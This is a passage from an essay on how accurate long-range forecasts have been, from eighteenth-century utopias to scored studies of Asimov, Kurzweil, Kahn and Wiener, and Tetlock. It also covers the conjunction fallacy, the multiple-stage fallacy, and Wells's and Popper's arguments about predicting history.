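Some authors set whole books in the future. In 1733, Samuel Madden, an Anglican clergyman in Ireland, published *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century*, a book of fictional letters from the late 1990s that an angel delivers to the narrator in 1728. In them, British diplomats in Constantinople, Rome, Paris and Moscow write to a minister of King George VI. Dynasties have changed and the Jesuits, a Catholic order, have become immensely powerful. But ambassadors still do business by long letters, and they worry about court favourites and Catholic plots much as their predecessors did in 1733.

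*The Reign of George VI, 1900–1925*, by an unknown author, appeared in 1763, as Britain was winning the Seven Years' War against France. Its king leads his armies in person, defeats Russia and France, and takes the French crown. His soldiers fight with muskets, cannon and cavalry, and his navy uses sailing ships. At home he builds a splendid new city in Rutland, and goods move by canal. The American colonies are still loyal to Britain.

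The colonies declared independence 13 years after the book came out. During the real years 1900 to 1925, Britain fought a world war as the ally of France and Russia, with aircraft, submarines and poison gas. (A George VI did reign in the twentieth century, from 1936, but that is hardly a triumph of forecasting when the king in 1763 was George III.)

Madden was mocking the politics of his own time, and the anonymous writer of 1763 produced a patriotic fantasy, so neither was necessarily trying to predict the future. But both could have invented anything they liked, and what they left unchanged shows what they thought was permanent. Madden kept the courts and the couriers, and the anonymous writer kept horses, sailing ships and a king who led his army.

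In *The Year 2440* (1771), by the French writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier, the narrator falls asleep in Paris and wakes up almost seven centuries later. A temple to clemency has replaced the Bastille, the royal prison. Slavery has ended, the hospitals are clean, and the king has limited powers and walks among his people. Mercier later called himself the true prophet of the Revolution. Parisians began demolishing the Bastille in 1789, only 18 years after the book appeared and more than six centuries before the year in which it is set.

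Nobody can fully judge Mercier's predictions until 2440, but his future Paris closely resembles the Paris of 1771 in many ways. It has a king, people travel on foot or by horse and carriage, and wives obey their husbands. He also expected the authorities to burn most of the old books because they thought a small library of good ones was enough. His Parisians have better morals and laws than the people of 1771, but few new machines.

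The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and politician, made one of the most successful social forecasts of the period. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the revolutionary government, and it came out in 1795, a year after he died in prison. Condorcet expected slavery to end, colonies to become independent and women to have the same rights as men. He thought better farming would produce more food on less land, people would live much longer, and funds using the mathematics of life expectancy would support the old and the widowed. Much of this has happened in many countries. He also expected nations to give up war, which they have not done, and he wrote little about factories or huge cities.

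### Wishes and their consequences

| | Capabilities foreseen | Social forms foreseen | Date | Expected great change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Bacon | Several machines | None | None given | No |
| D'Ailly | None | None | Right | Yes |
| Cusa | None | None | Wrong | Yes |
| Francis Bacon | Several machines | Organised research | None given | In knowledge and its uses |
| Boyle | 10 of 24 on a strict reading | None | None given | In knowledge and its uses |
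| Huygens | Light engines, new vehicles | None | None given | No |
| Madden | None | None | Wrong | Only in who holds power |
| *Reign of George VI* | None | None | Wrong | Only in who holds power |
| Mercier | Few | Several reforms | Too late | Yes |
| Condorcet | Longer life, larger harvests | Equal rights, pensions | None given | Yes |

Writers before 1800 foresaw the capabilities they wished for far more often than the social order that came with them. Roger Bacon, Francis Bacon, Boyle and Huygens expected or hoped for flight, but none described airports, passports or holidays abroad. No one in the table described a country where fewer than one worker in twenty is in farming and most people work for wages in towns.

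Francis Bacon, Mercier and Condorcet are partial exceptions, but they foresaw institutions and reforms that they wanted. Consequences that nobody hopes for, such as commuting, are much harder to foresee than things people wish for, such as a flying machine or the end of slavery.

This pattern is uncertain because it rests on only ten texts, and all the authors we can name were educated European men. Nobody knows what most people expected. Even printed books could disappear, as most of the thousand or so copies of Madden's *Memoirs* did soon after printing, apparently because he withdrew them.

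Later readers also chose what to reprint. According to *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 2*, compilers after 1789 published collections of old statements that seemed to foretell the French Revolution. One example is *Remarkable extracts selected from a work printed in ... 1687*, a 1793 pamphlet whose editor, E. May, picked out passages by the French Protestant Pierre Jurieu that resembled current events, such as the fall of the Pope's authority and the end of noble titles. A reader who sees only the extracts can't tell how much of the original was wrong.

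This kind of selection probably favours predictions about machines, because readers can easily recognise an aeroplane in a thirteenth-century sentence about artificial wings but might not notice a prophecy in one about clerks and wages. So the number of successes in famous extracts is weak evidence of how well people predicted the future.

Complete texts are better evidence. Boyle's list includes his failures, and the full text of *The Reign of George VI* describes a future that still relies on horses and sails. Selection also can't easily explain why no well-known text before 1800 describes industrial society as a whole. Such a text would be at least as famous as Roger Bacon's letter, and the compilers of the 1790s show that readers searched for forecasts about society. Somebody may have written one that is now lost, so it is safer to conclude that such forecasts were rare than that nobody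 made one.

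## How accurate have detailed long-range forecasts been since 1900?

Forecasting became a profession in the twentieth century, with governments, companies and foundations paying for long reports on the decades ahead. Popular writers also published predictions. Researchers have since scored every prediction they could check in some of these texts. Most of the scores fall between 30 and 50 per cent correct, but they depend heavily on who does the scoring.

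### Choosing whom to score

Assessing only forecasters who are famous for being right makes forecasters in general look accurate. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this bias by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the leading science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, so he wasn't a neutral judge of whether futurists deserve attention.

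At Karnofsky's request, the firm Arb Research searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to base a prediction on. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally assumed that the author was looking as far ahead as he did in his dated ones. Karnofsky kept only the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

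In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected ground traffic to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein did worst, with only one correct out of the 17 harder predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong.

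Karnofsky calls the combined record "mediocre" but not "hopeless". That seems fair for Asimov and Clarke, who were right almost half the time on predictions that were often far from obvious. But nobody in 1964 asked a group of engineers to judge Asimov's predictions, so we can't tell how much he knew that they didn't.

A blogger who started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists was much harsher, judging that every one of them had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, while Alvin Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to mark. The blogger found better forecasters only by choosing them from memory. One, the economist Bryan Caplan, had been right every time, mainly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's bold ones.

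In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade all hundred on a five-point scale, from "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?") at the bottom to "Bingo" at the top.

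The largest collection covers 16 reports by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Open Philanthropy chose the reports, partly for their analytical rigour, and Mullins (2018) checked their predictions in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Her team found 761 predictions that were clear enough to assess, but could establish what had happened for only 435. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 was a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

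In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists for forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasts some chance of being accurate. After the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers and published the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

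The table also includes two scorings of Kurzweil.

| Forecasts | Who chose them | Number | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Arb, from their non-fiction | 458 | 30 or more | Arb marked it correct (ambiguous items left out) | 44%, 47% and 32% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Armstrong, from one book | 172 | 10 | Volunteers marked it true or weakly true | 42% from one group, 30% from another |
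| Kurzweil, for 2019 | Armstrong, from the same book | 105 | 20 | The same | 24% |
| Kahn and Wiener | The forecasters | 100 | 33 | Experts' average mark in the top two grades | About 45% |
| Sixteen official and industry reports | Open Philanthropy chose the reports | 435 | 10 or more | The event happened near the forecast date | About 35% |
| Nuclear weapons and borders | Tetlock | At least 25 per person | 5, 10 and 25 | Higher probabilities for the places that changed | Good on nuclear weapons, weaker on borders |

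Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent success rate would be respectable if they had claimed to be right about half the time, but they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they probably didn't mean anything weaker. They gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour imply a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have put the hundred "very likely" innovations higher still. Karnofsky argues that overconfidence and ignorance are different faults, and that a forecaster who is far too sure of himself may still be worth reading. That is reasonable, but the reader then has to lower the forecaster's probabilities.

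### How one forecaster can score 86 per cent or 7

Kurzweil, who bases his forecasts on curves of accelerating progress, has judged 127 of 147 of his own predictions correct, or 86 per cent. Of the 127, 12 were off by a year or two. Counting those 12 as wrong lowers the figure to 78 per cent.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil made in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers judged 42 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true, and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, which a colleague recruited through another website, put the true share at only 30 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

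Armstrong later repeated the exercise, asking 34 volunteers to assess the book's predictions for 2019. They judged 24 per cent true or weakly true and 52 per cent plainly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality. One was that phone calls would include three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

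Some of the gap between 86 per cent and 7 per cent comes from vague wording, which usually lets someone who wants a prediction to be true find a sense in which it is. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computation would be "everywhere", so that a student without a computer would "rarely" be a problem. The volunteers disagreed about this prediction more than any other, probably because they had different ideas of "everywhere" and "rarely".

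Scorers also have to decide what counts as a single prediction. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, for a score of one out of two. A scorer who treated the whole sentence as one prediction would mark it false. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, thought Kurzweil deserved a score of 10 to 20 per cent.

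How a scorer treats ambiguous predictions can matter as much. Arb marked 23 of Asimov's predictions correct, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous ones and puts Asimov's accuracy at 44 per cent. Counting them all as wrong would lower that to 35 per cent, and counting them all as right would raise it to 56 per cent.

Easy predictions raise a score without showing much foresight. Heinlein got credit for saying that nobody would travel through time. The volunteers gave their best mark for 2019 to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, though Armstrong defends that prediction because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. Arb's difficulty ratings help, but the raters already knew the outcomes, and it is hard to remember how strange something sounded before it happened.

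Predictions can also succeed or fail together. A forecaster who expects faster chips can predict faster laptops, faster supercomputers and better speech recognition, and may get three hits from one correct belief. Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality lowered his score in the same way, because one mistaken belief led to several misses. A list of 105 predictions may therefore contain far fewer than 105 independent tests.

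Finally, the scorers did not all assess the same predictions. The 7 per cent score is for a list on Wikipedia, the 42 per cent for predictions from one book, and the 86 per cent for predictions Kurzweil selected himself. Scores for Kahn and Wiener's book also differ. Mullins checked 32 of its forecasts and found that 12, or 38 per cent, were successful, compared with about 45 per cent of the hundred in Albright's study.

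### Inventions, dates and daily life

An average score doesn't show which kinds of prediction come true. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives the totals and the figures for the first group, so the figures for the second are the difference between them. The table leaves out ambiguous predictions.

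| | What technology could do | Its interaction with the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 correct | 12 of 37 correct |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 | 44 of 110 |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 | 5 of 26 |
| Total | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted capabilities more accurately than social changes. This matches the pattern before 1800, when writers foresaw flying machines more often than the society that would use them. The evidence is limited because Clarke made most of the predictions, and those about society may have been bolder. Arb also excluded predictions unrelated to technology, so the table doesn't cover forecasts purely about marriage or government.

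Some technologies are easier to predict than others. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with about 45 per cent of the whole list. The experts gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. They gave some of the lowest marks to human hibernation and to the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Engineers had already shown that nuclear excavation was possible by blasting a large crater in Nevada in 1962, but the forecast was wrong about whether people would choose to use it.

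None of these assessments scores adoption separately, which matters because an invention can exist for decades before most people use it. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was right because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be common by then was wrong.

Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 236 (56 per cent) had come true at some point, but only 152 (36 per cent) had done so close enough to the predicted date. So about a third of the predicted events that did happen came at the wrong time.

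Forecasters who extended a measured trend were on time in 49 per cent of cases, and panels of experts in 17 per cent. Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concludes that every method beats guessing. Her results don't support this for the experts, because she tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. The 21 per cent also assumes that the event will happen within a 59-year period. Some predicted events never happen, so someone who guessed blindly both whether and when they would happen would succeed less often.

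An earlier study from the same consultancy, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covered only technology forecasts, using 300 that the consultancy had analysed for the US Defense Department. It found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's later figures don't support the finding about experts. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in her analysis had come true at all, a lower share than for any other method with a large sample. But almost all of the 58 came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low share may reflect that report more than experts in general.

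The two studies also differ on whether forecasts for the near future are more accurate. Fye and colleagues found that they were. Mullins found almost no difference, with success rates of 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead and 37 per cent for those more than twenty years ahead. Kurzweil's score was much lower for 2019 than for 2009, but the two lists contained different predictions.

Subjects that change slowly are easier to forecast. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4 per cent too high. Most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, which made the total easier to predict. In Mullins's sample, 41 per cent of forecasts about population succeeded, compared with 19 per cent of forecasts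 about the economy.

Tetlock's forecasters did well at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper, compares random pairs of countries, one that did and one that did not, and measures how often forecasters had given the first a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Forecasts about borders were less accurate, scoring 0.86 even over five years.

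These scores look far better than Kurzweil's, but the tasks were very different. Since 1988, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have declared themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that ranking Pakistan above Iceland took no great skill. They also list small samples, a flawed probability scale and rushed forecasters among the study's weaknesses. Still, the results are evidence against the view that nobody can know anything about world politics 25 years ahead.

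### Forecasts that expected too little

Forecasters who predicted hoverboards and human hibernation expected too much, but others were too cautious. In 1995, the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll argued that online shopping was fundamentally mistaken because buyers needed to touch goods and deal with salespeople. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July, according to Quartz.

The 1964 RAND experts were also often too cautious about timing. In Mullins's data, the events they correctly foresaw happened, on average, about six years earlier than predicted. A few seem to have happened before the experts made the forecast. For example, they expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

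Mullins concludes that forecasters are as likely to name dates that are too late as too early, and so do Fye and colleagues. But the error in a predicted date can be measured only once the event has happened. In Mullins's sample, 187 forecasts had not come true when she checked. If any of those events do happen, nearly all will have come later than predicted. So forecasters named dates that were too early more often than the balanced average suggests. The six-year error of the RAND experts would also shrink, or even reverse, if some of their unrealised predictions came true.

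The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, reported in 2026 that experts had been underestimating progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. A test score doesn't show how many firms will use a system or what will happen to their employees, so experts could underestimate the scores and still overestimate the effects.

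These scores leave out the developments that forecasters failed to imagine, because scorers grade only the predictions that forecasters wrote down. A writer in 1964 who described the kitchens and telephones of 2014 but never considered that the Soviet Union might be gone by then would lose no marks for the omission. Someone who made only ten safe predictions about 2014 could get full marks and still have had little idea of what life would be like.

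### Changes larger than any in the record

Every scored forecast was about a world the forecaster would still have mostly recognised. Mullins's team had to check predictions about gross national product, a term that went out of use in the 1990s, and about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist. With some interpretation, they could still compare most such predictions with the facts. A larger change would make this much harder. A scorer could mark the merchant of 1450 wrong for predicting that his guild would lend money to the king in 2000, but that would not show how much modern London differs from what he imagined.

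Tetlock and colleagues excluded very rare events because forecasters could score well on them by always predicting no change. They used only subjects on which 5 to 25 per cent of cases change over 25 years. This made the test fairer, but it also means the results don't measure how well anyone predicts something that has happened once or never. Tetlock also collected some 100-year forecasts about nuclear war, which nobody can fully score until 2097.

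A hit rate of 40 per cent for predictions about the twentieth century doesn't mean that each predicted detail of life after a singularity has a 40 per cent chance of being right, because Asimov and the merchant were both describing futures that people much like them would make.

Most of the forecasts researchers have collected about changes on this scale can't be checked yet. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records on short-range questions) about threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much.

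## Why do the details fail?

A forecast of daily life after a singularity has to get many things right at once, and most of them depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Even someone who knew all those discoveries would have to guess how people would use them.

### The arithmetic of a long list

A conjunction is a statement that is true only if all of its parts are true. It can't be more probable than its least probable part, because every part is true in any future where the whole statement is true. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The rule applies whether or not the parts affect each other.

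Suppose a forecaster thinks a radical change has a 50 per cent chance of happening this century, and adds ten details about life afterwards. She is unusually good at this, so each detail has an 80 per cent chance of being right if the change happens and all the earlier details are right. The chance that her whole forecast is right is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. An eleventh, equally reliable detail would lower this to about 4 per cent.

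The same arithmetic makes the broad claim more likely, because it is true if any one of several things happens. Suppose ten independent routes could lead to a radical change, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. But a forecaster who had to name the route in advance would probably be wrong.

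Correlation between the details alters both figures. One detail often makes another more likely. If machines do all the paid work, for instance, governments are more likely to pay everyone an income. Suppose the first detail has an 80 per cent chance and each later one has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have come true. The whole portrait then has a 25 per cent chance. If all ten details come true or fail together, the chance is 40 per cent, which is the maximum because the change and the first detail alone have only a 40 per cent chance.

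Links between the routes usually make the broad claim less probable. All four of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence depend on continued research, so a long war could block them all. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good, in which case each of our ten routes has a 19 per cent chance, or bad, in which case each has a 1 per cent chance. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 65 to 49 per cent. If the routes always succeed or fail together, it is only 10 per cent. (Routes that exclude each other have the opposite effect. Ten of them at 10 per cent each would make the change certain.)

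This arithmetic shows that a long portrait will probably contain mistakes, but not that most of it will be wrong. If the change comes and the ten details are independent, a forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least seven of them right, which would be a good forecast. A forecaster who is right 40 per cent of the time, a little below Asimov's score, has only a 5 per cent chance of getting at least seven right and about one chance in 10,000 of getting all ten. So a long list is much less reliable when each detail is unlikely to be right, and the conjunction rule doesn't explain why the details are unlikely to be right.

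### Why detail sounds convincing

People often find the longer story more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on more than 3,000 people. The best-known problem in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people judged her more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

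In July 1982, they also asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another considered the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high. The average was likewise lower for a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption (0.22 per cent) than for the same drop with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36 per cent).

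Tversky and Kahneman think that a plausible cause makes the outcome easier to believe. In an experiment that supports this, students read that Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of a different man, Mr G., the error rate fell to 29 per cent. The extra condition made the statement less probable in both versions, but it helped to explain the heart attack only in the first.

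The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so those who read about the suspension alone may never have thought of an invasion of Poland. In that case, mentioning the invasion gave the others a useful hint, and no individual contradicted himself. But this can't explain the mistakes about Mr F., because those students saw both statements side by side.

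To check whether the students had taken "probable" to mean something like "believable", Tversky and Kahneman designed a bet that didn't use the word. They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. Of the students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, apparently because its share of greens was closer to the die's.

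Rewording the question can make this error less common. On the health survey question, 65 per cent of students made it when asked to estimate percentages, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Tversky and Kahneman also chose problems that they expected to produce mistakes, so we can't infer from their figures how often readers of ordinary forecasts are misled.

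Still, futurists write the kind of story that produced the mistakes. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point and invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds. For example, line 6 of the forecast for 2100 in the first section included marriages on ten-year contracts. If the forecaster added that couples will want short contracts because they expect to live for centuries, the line would sound more likely but be less likely, because it would also require the long lives.

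Forecasters can have a good reason to add detail anyway. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of inflation between 6 and 9 per cent may be more useful than one between 3 and 12 per cent, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. A forecaster can reasonably accept a lower chance of being right in order to say something more informative, but it is a mistake to treat the extra information as a reason to believe the forecast.

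### Splitting an event into too many stages

Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look far too unlikely. In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall, but he became the candidate the next year.

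Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't prove Silver wrong. But Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a sceptic breaks an event into many stages, gives each a middling probability, multiplies them and gets a tiny number. Since people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 per cent, they can make almost anything look impossible by listing enough stages.

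One problem is that the later probabilities should assume success at the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90 per cent, his chance of surviving all six would have been about 14 per cent.

The sceptic may also list stages that the event doesn't require. A critic of Huygens's gunpowder engine could have multiplied together the probabilities of making it safe, light and steady enough for aircraft, and correctly concluded that people would almost certainly never fly with one, but people flew with petrol engines instead.

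A sceptic can make the same mistake about the broad claim by listing everything that has to go well on one route to radical change and ignoring the other routes. But a detailed forecast is fully correct only if every detail is correct. If it includes most people living in simulated cities and they don't, it is wrong about that, whatever else happens. We can therefore fairly estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its details, provided that each probability takes the earlier details into account.

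Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier experiments in which people generally gave a conjunction a higher probability than their own estimates for its parts implied. So a reader who judges a story as a whole will tend to believe it too much, while a sceptic who splits it into twenty stages may believe it too little.

### Wells's heap of sand

The novelist H. G. Wells thought that we could know the future of humanity in outline even though we can't know what will happen to any one person. He made the case in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in January 1902 (The Spectator, 1902). In the printed version, *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913), he starts with geology. Fossils had been lying around for as long as people had existed, but scientists had begun using them to reconstruct animals that no human had ever seen only in the previous hundred years. Wells suggested that people could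 learn about the future if they studied the causes at work in society as carefully as geologists studied fossils.

He compared society to a cartload of sand. When the cart tips, nobody can predict where a particular grain will land, but the heap's rough shape is predictable because the differences between the grains average out. The same happens with people who choose independently. If each of 10,000 families has an even chance of moving out of a city, nobody can predict which families will go, but the number who go will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time.

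Wells acknowledged the objection that people's thoughts and feelings spread to others, whereas a heavy grain has no noticeable influence on the other grains. A Napoleon even seems able to take over the whole heap. Wells replied that without Napoleon, other men would have made the conquests and written the laws. He believed history would have followed much the same course if Napoleon, Julius Caesar, the poet Robert Burns and several others had all been swapped at birth.

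This is a statement of faith more than an argument, and Wells admitted that his view was extreme. He also conceded that we can't foresee the great man or allow for "accidents and accelerations and delays", and claimed only that the lasting results would be predictable if the generalisation was broad enough. By that standard, a forecaster in 1780 could have expected the old monarchies of Europe to weaken, but could not have given the date, the battles or the name of the winner.

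His own forecasts for the twentieth century were mostly of this broad kind, and several were good. He expected crowded cities to spread out, education to improve, and the changes of the new century to dwarf those of the nineteenth. He also expected a world state, perhaps in two hundred years and perhaps in a thousand. He said only that "We can see no detail" beyond that. He called the question of what would come after man "the most insoluble question in the whole world".

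### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper was much less hopeful than Wells about finding laws of social development. He attacked what he called historicism, the belief that someone who discovers the laws or rhythms of history can forecast its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's argument in five steps:

1. What people know has a strong influence on what happens in history.
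2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can't be a theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends on step 2. Popper thought this step was convincing on its own, because if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will first learn tomorrow. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. McDonough connects step 2 with Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, so that even complete knowledge of the present would not be enough to predict what comes next. But the point about tomorrow's discoveries would hold even if the world were deterministic.

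McDonough gives the example of the English economist Thomas Malthus. Based on the best knowledge of his day, Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply until mass starvation became inevitable. That didn't happen, because people later learned to grow more food, manage land better and limit births. Malthus could not have included these discoveries in his forecast without making them himself.

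The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made this last point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

The story rules out only predictions that describe the new idea. Someone with no idea of a wheel could still predict that people will find an easier way to move heavy loads. Roger Bacon predicted something like a car in this way, by describing what it would do. Even after someone has described a wheel to the tribe, whether the tribe will build carts and what it will use them for are still questions about the future.

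Spaceflight is a harder case for Popper, because people foresaw how it would work as well as what it would do. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that rocket engineers still use: v = u ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. An object in low orbit travels at about 8 km a second. With an exhaust speed of 4 km a second, m₀/m₁ has to be e², or about 7.4, so about 86 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch must be fuel and the oxygen to burn it (more in practice, because of gravity and air resistance). Such a rocket was difficult to build but clearly not impossible, and the first satellite went up in 1957.

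Tsiolkovsky could do this because the physics was already more than two centuries old. Wells gives two other examples of successful scientific prediction. Chemists predicted elements before finding them, as Dmitri Mendeleev did from gaps in his periodic table, and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell predicted the waves that Guglielmo Marconi later used to send messages. In each case the forecaster already had a theory and worked out what followed from it.

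Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 plan for communications satellites shows how far a forecast can get by reasoning from Newton's laws. Clarke correctly worked out that a satellite about 36,000 km above the equator would stay over the same point on the ground, and that three of them could relay signals around most of the world. But he assumed that radio equipment would still use valves, which burned out and needed replacing, so he expected people to live on board. The transistor was invented two years later, and the satellites that went into such orbits in the 1960s had no crews.

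Peter Urbach, a philosopher of science, argued in 1978 that Popper's arguments against historicism fail. Step 2 is too strong if it means that nobody can foresee any new knowledge. Step 3 also goes further than the first two steps justify, because some parts of history depend much less on new discoveries than others. For example, people could estimate how many adults would be alive in 2000 without foreseeing the transistor. Popper himself accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

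A more limited version of the argument survives these objections. A forecaster can work out the consequences of what people already know, but not of discoveries nobody has yet imagined. The further ahead the forecast, the more such discoveries are likely, and any of them can make a detail wrong, as the transistor did with Clarke's.

Popper's first two steps give us a reason to believe the broad claim, provided that knowledge keeps growing. We can expect research to produce surprises without knowing what they will be, just as an editor can expect to have news to print next year. If those surprises strongly influence history, we should expect life to change in ways that nobody can foresee.

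### People respond to machines and to forecasts

A forecast can become part of what people know, and a warning can easily fail because people act on it. McDonough argues that this happened to Karl Marx's prediction that workers would overthrow capitalism in the most advanced countries first. Employers and politicians could read Marx and act to prevent it. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced state insurance for sickness, accidents and old age in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Nobody can test how much difference Marx's books made.

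People's responses to inventions are just as hard to predict. *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) discusses this problem. It was written for a Fortune magazine series in which several eminent people were asked to imagine America in 1980. The Free Press describes the rest of the series as mostly cheerful, but von Neumann thought that technology was becoming too powerful for a world of separate nations.

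Von Neumann's technical forecasts had mixed results. He correctly expected computers to spread from scientific calculation into planning, industry and many other areas. He also looked forward to unlimited nuclear energy, and thought people would probably be deliberately altering the climate within a few decades, for example by spreading a thin layer of dark material on polar ice to melt it. Many people took the idea seriously. According to AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes*, the US Congress funded more research on rainmaking in 1958, and the Soviet Union was running large experiments.

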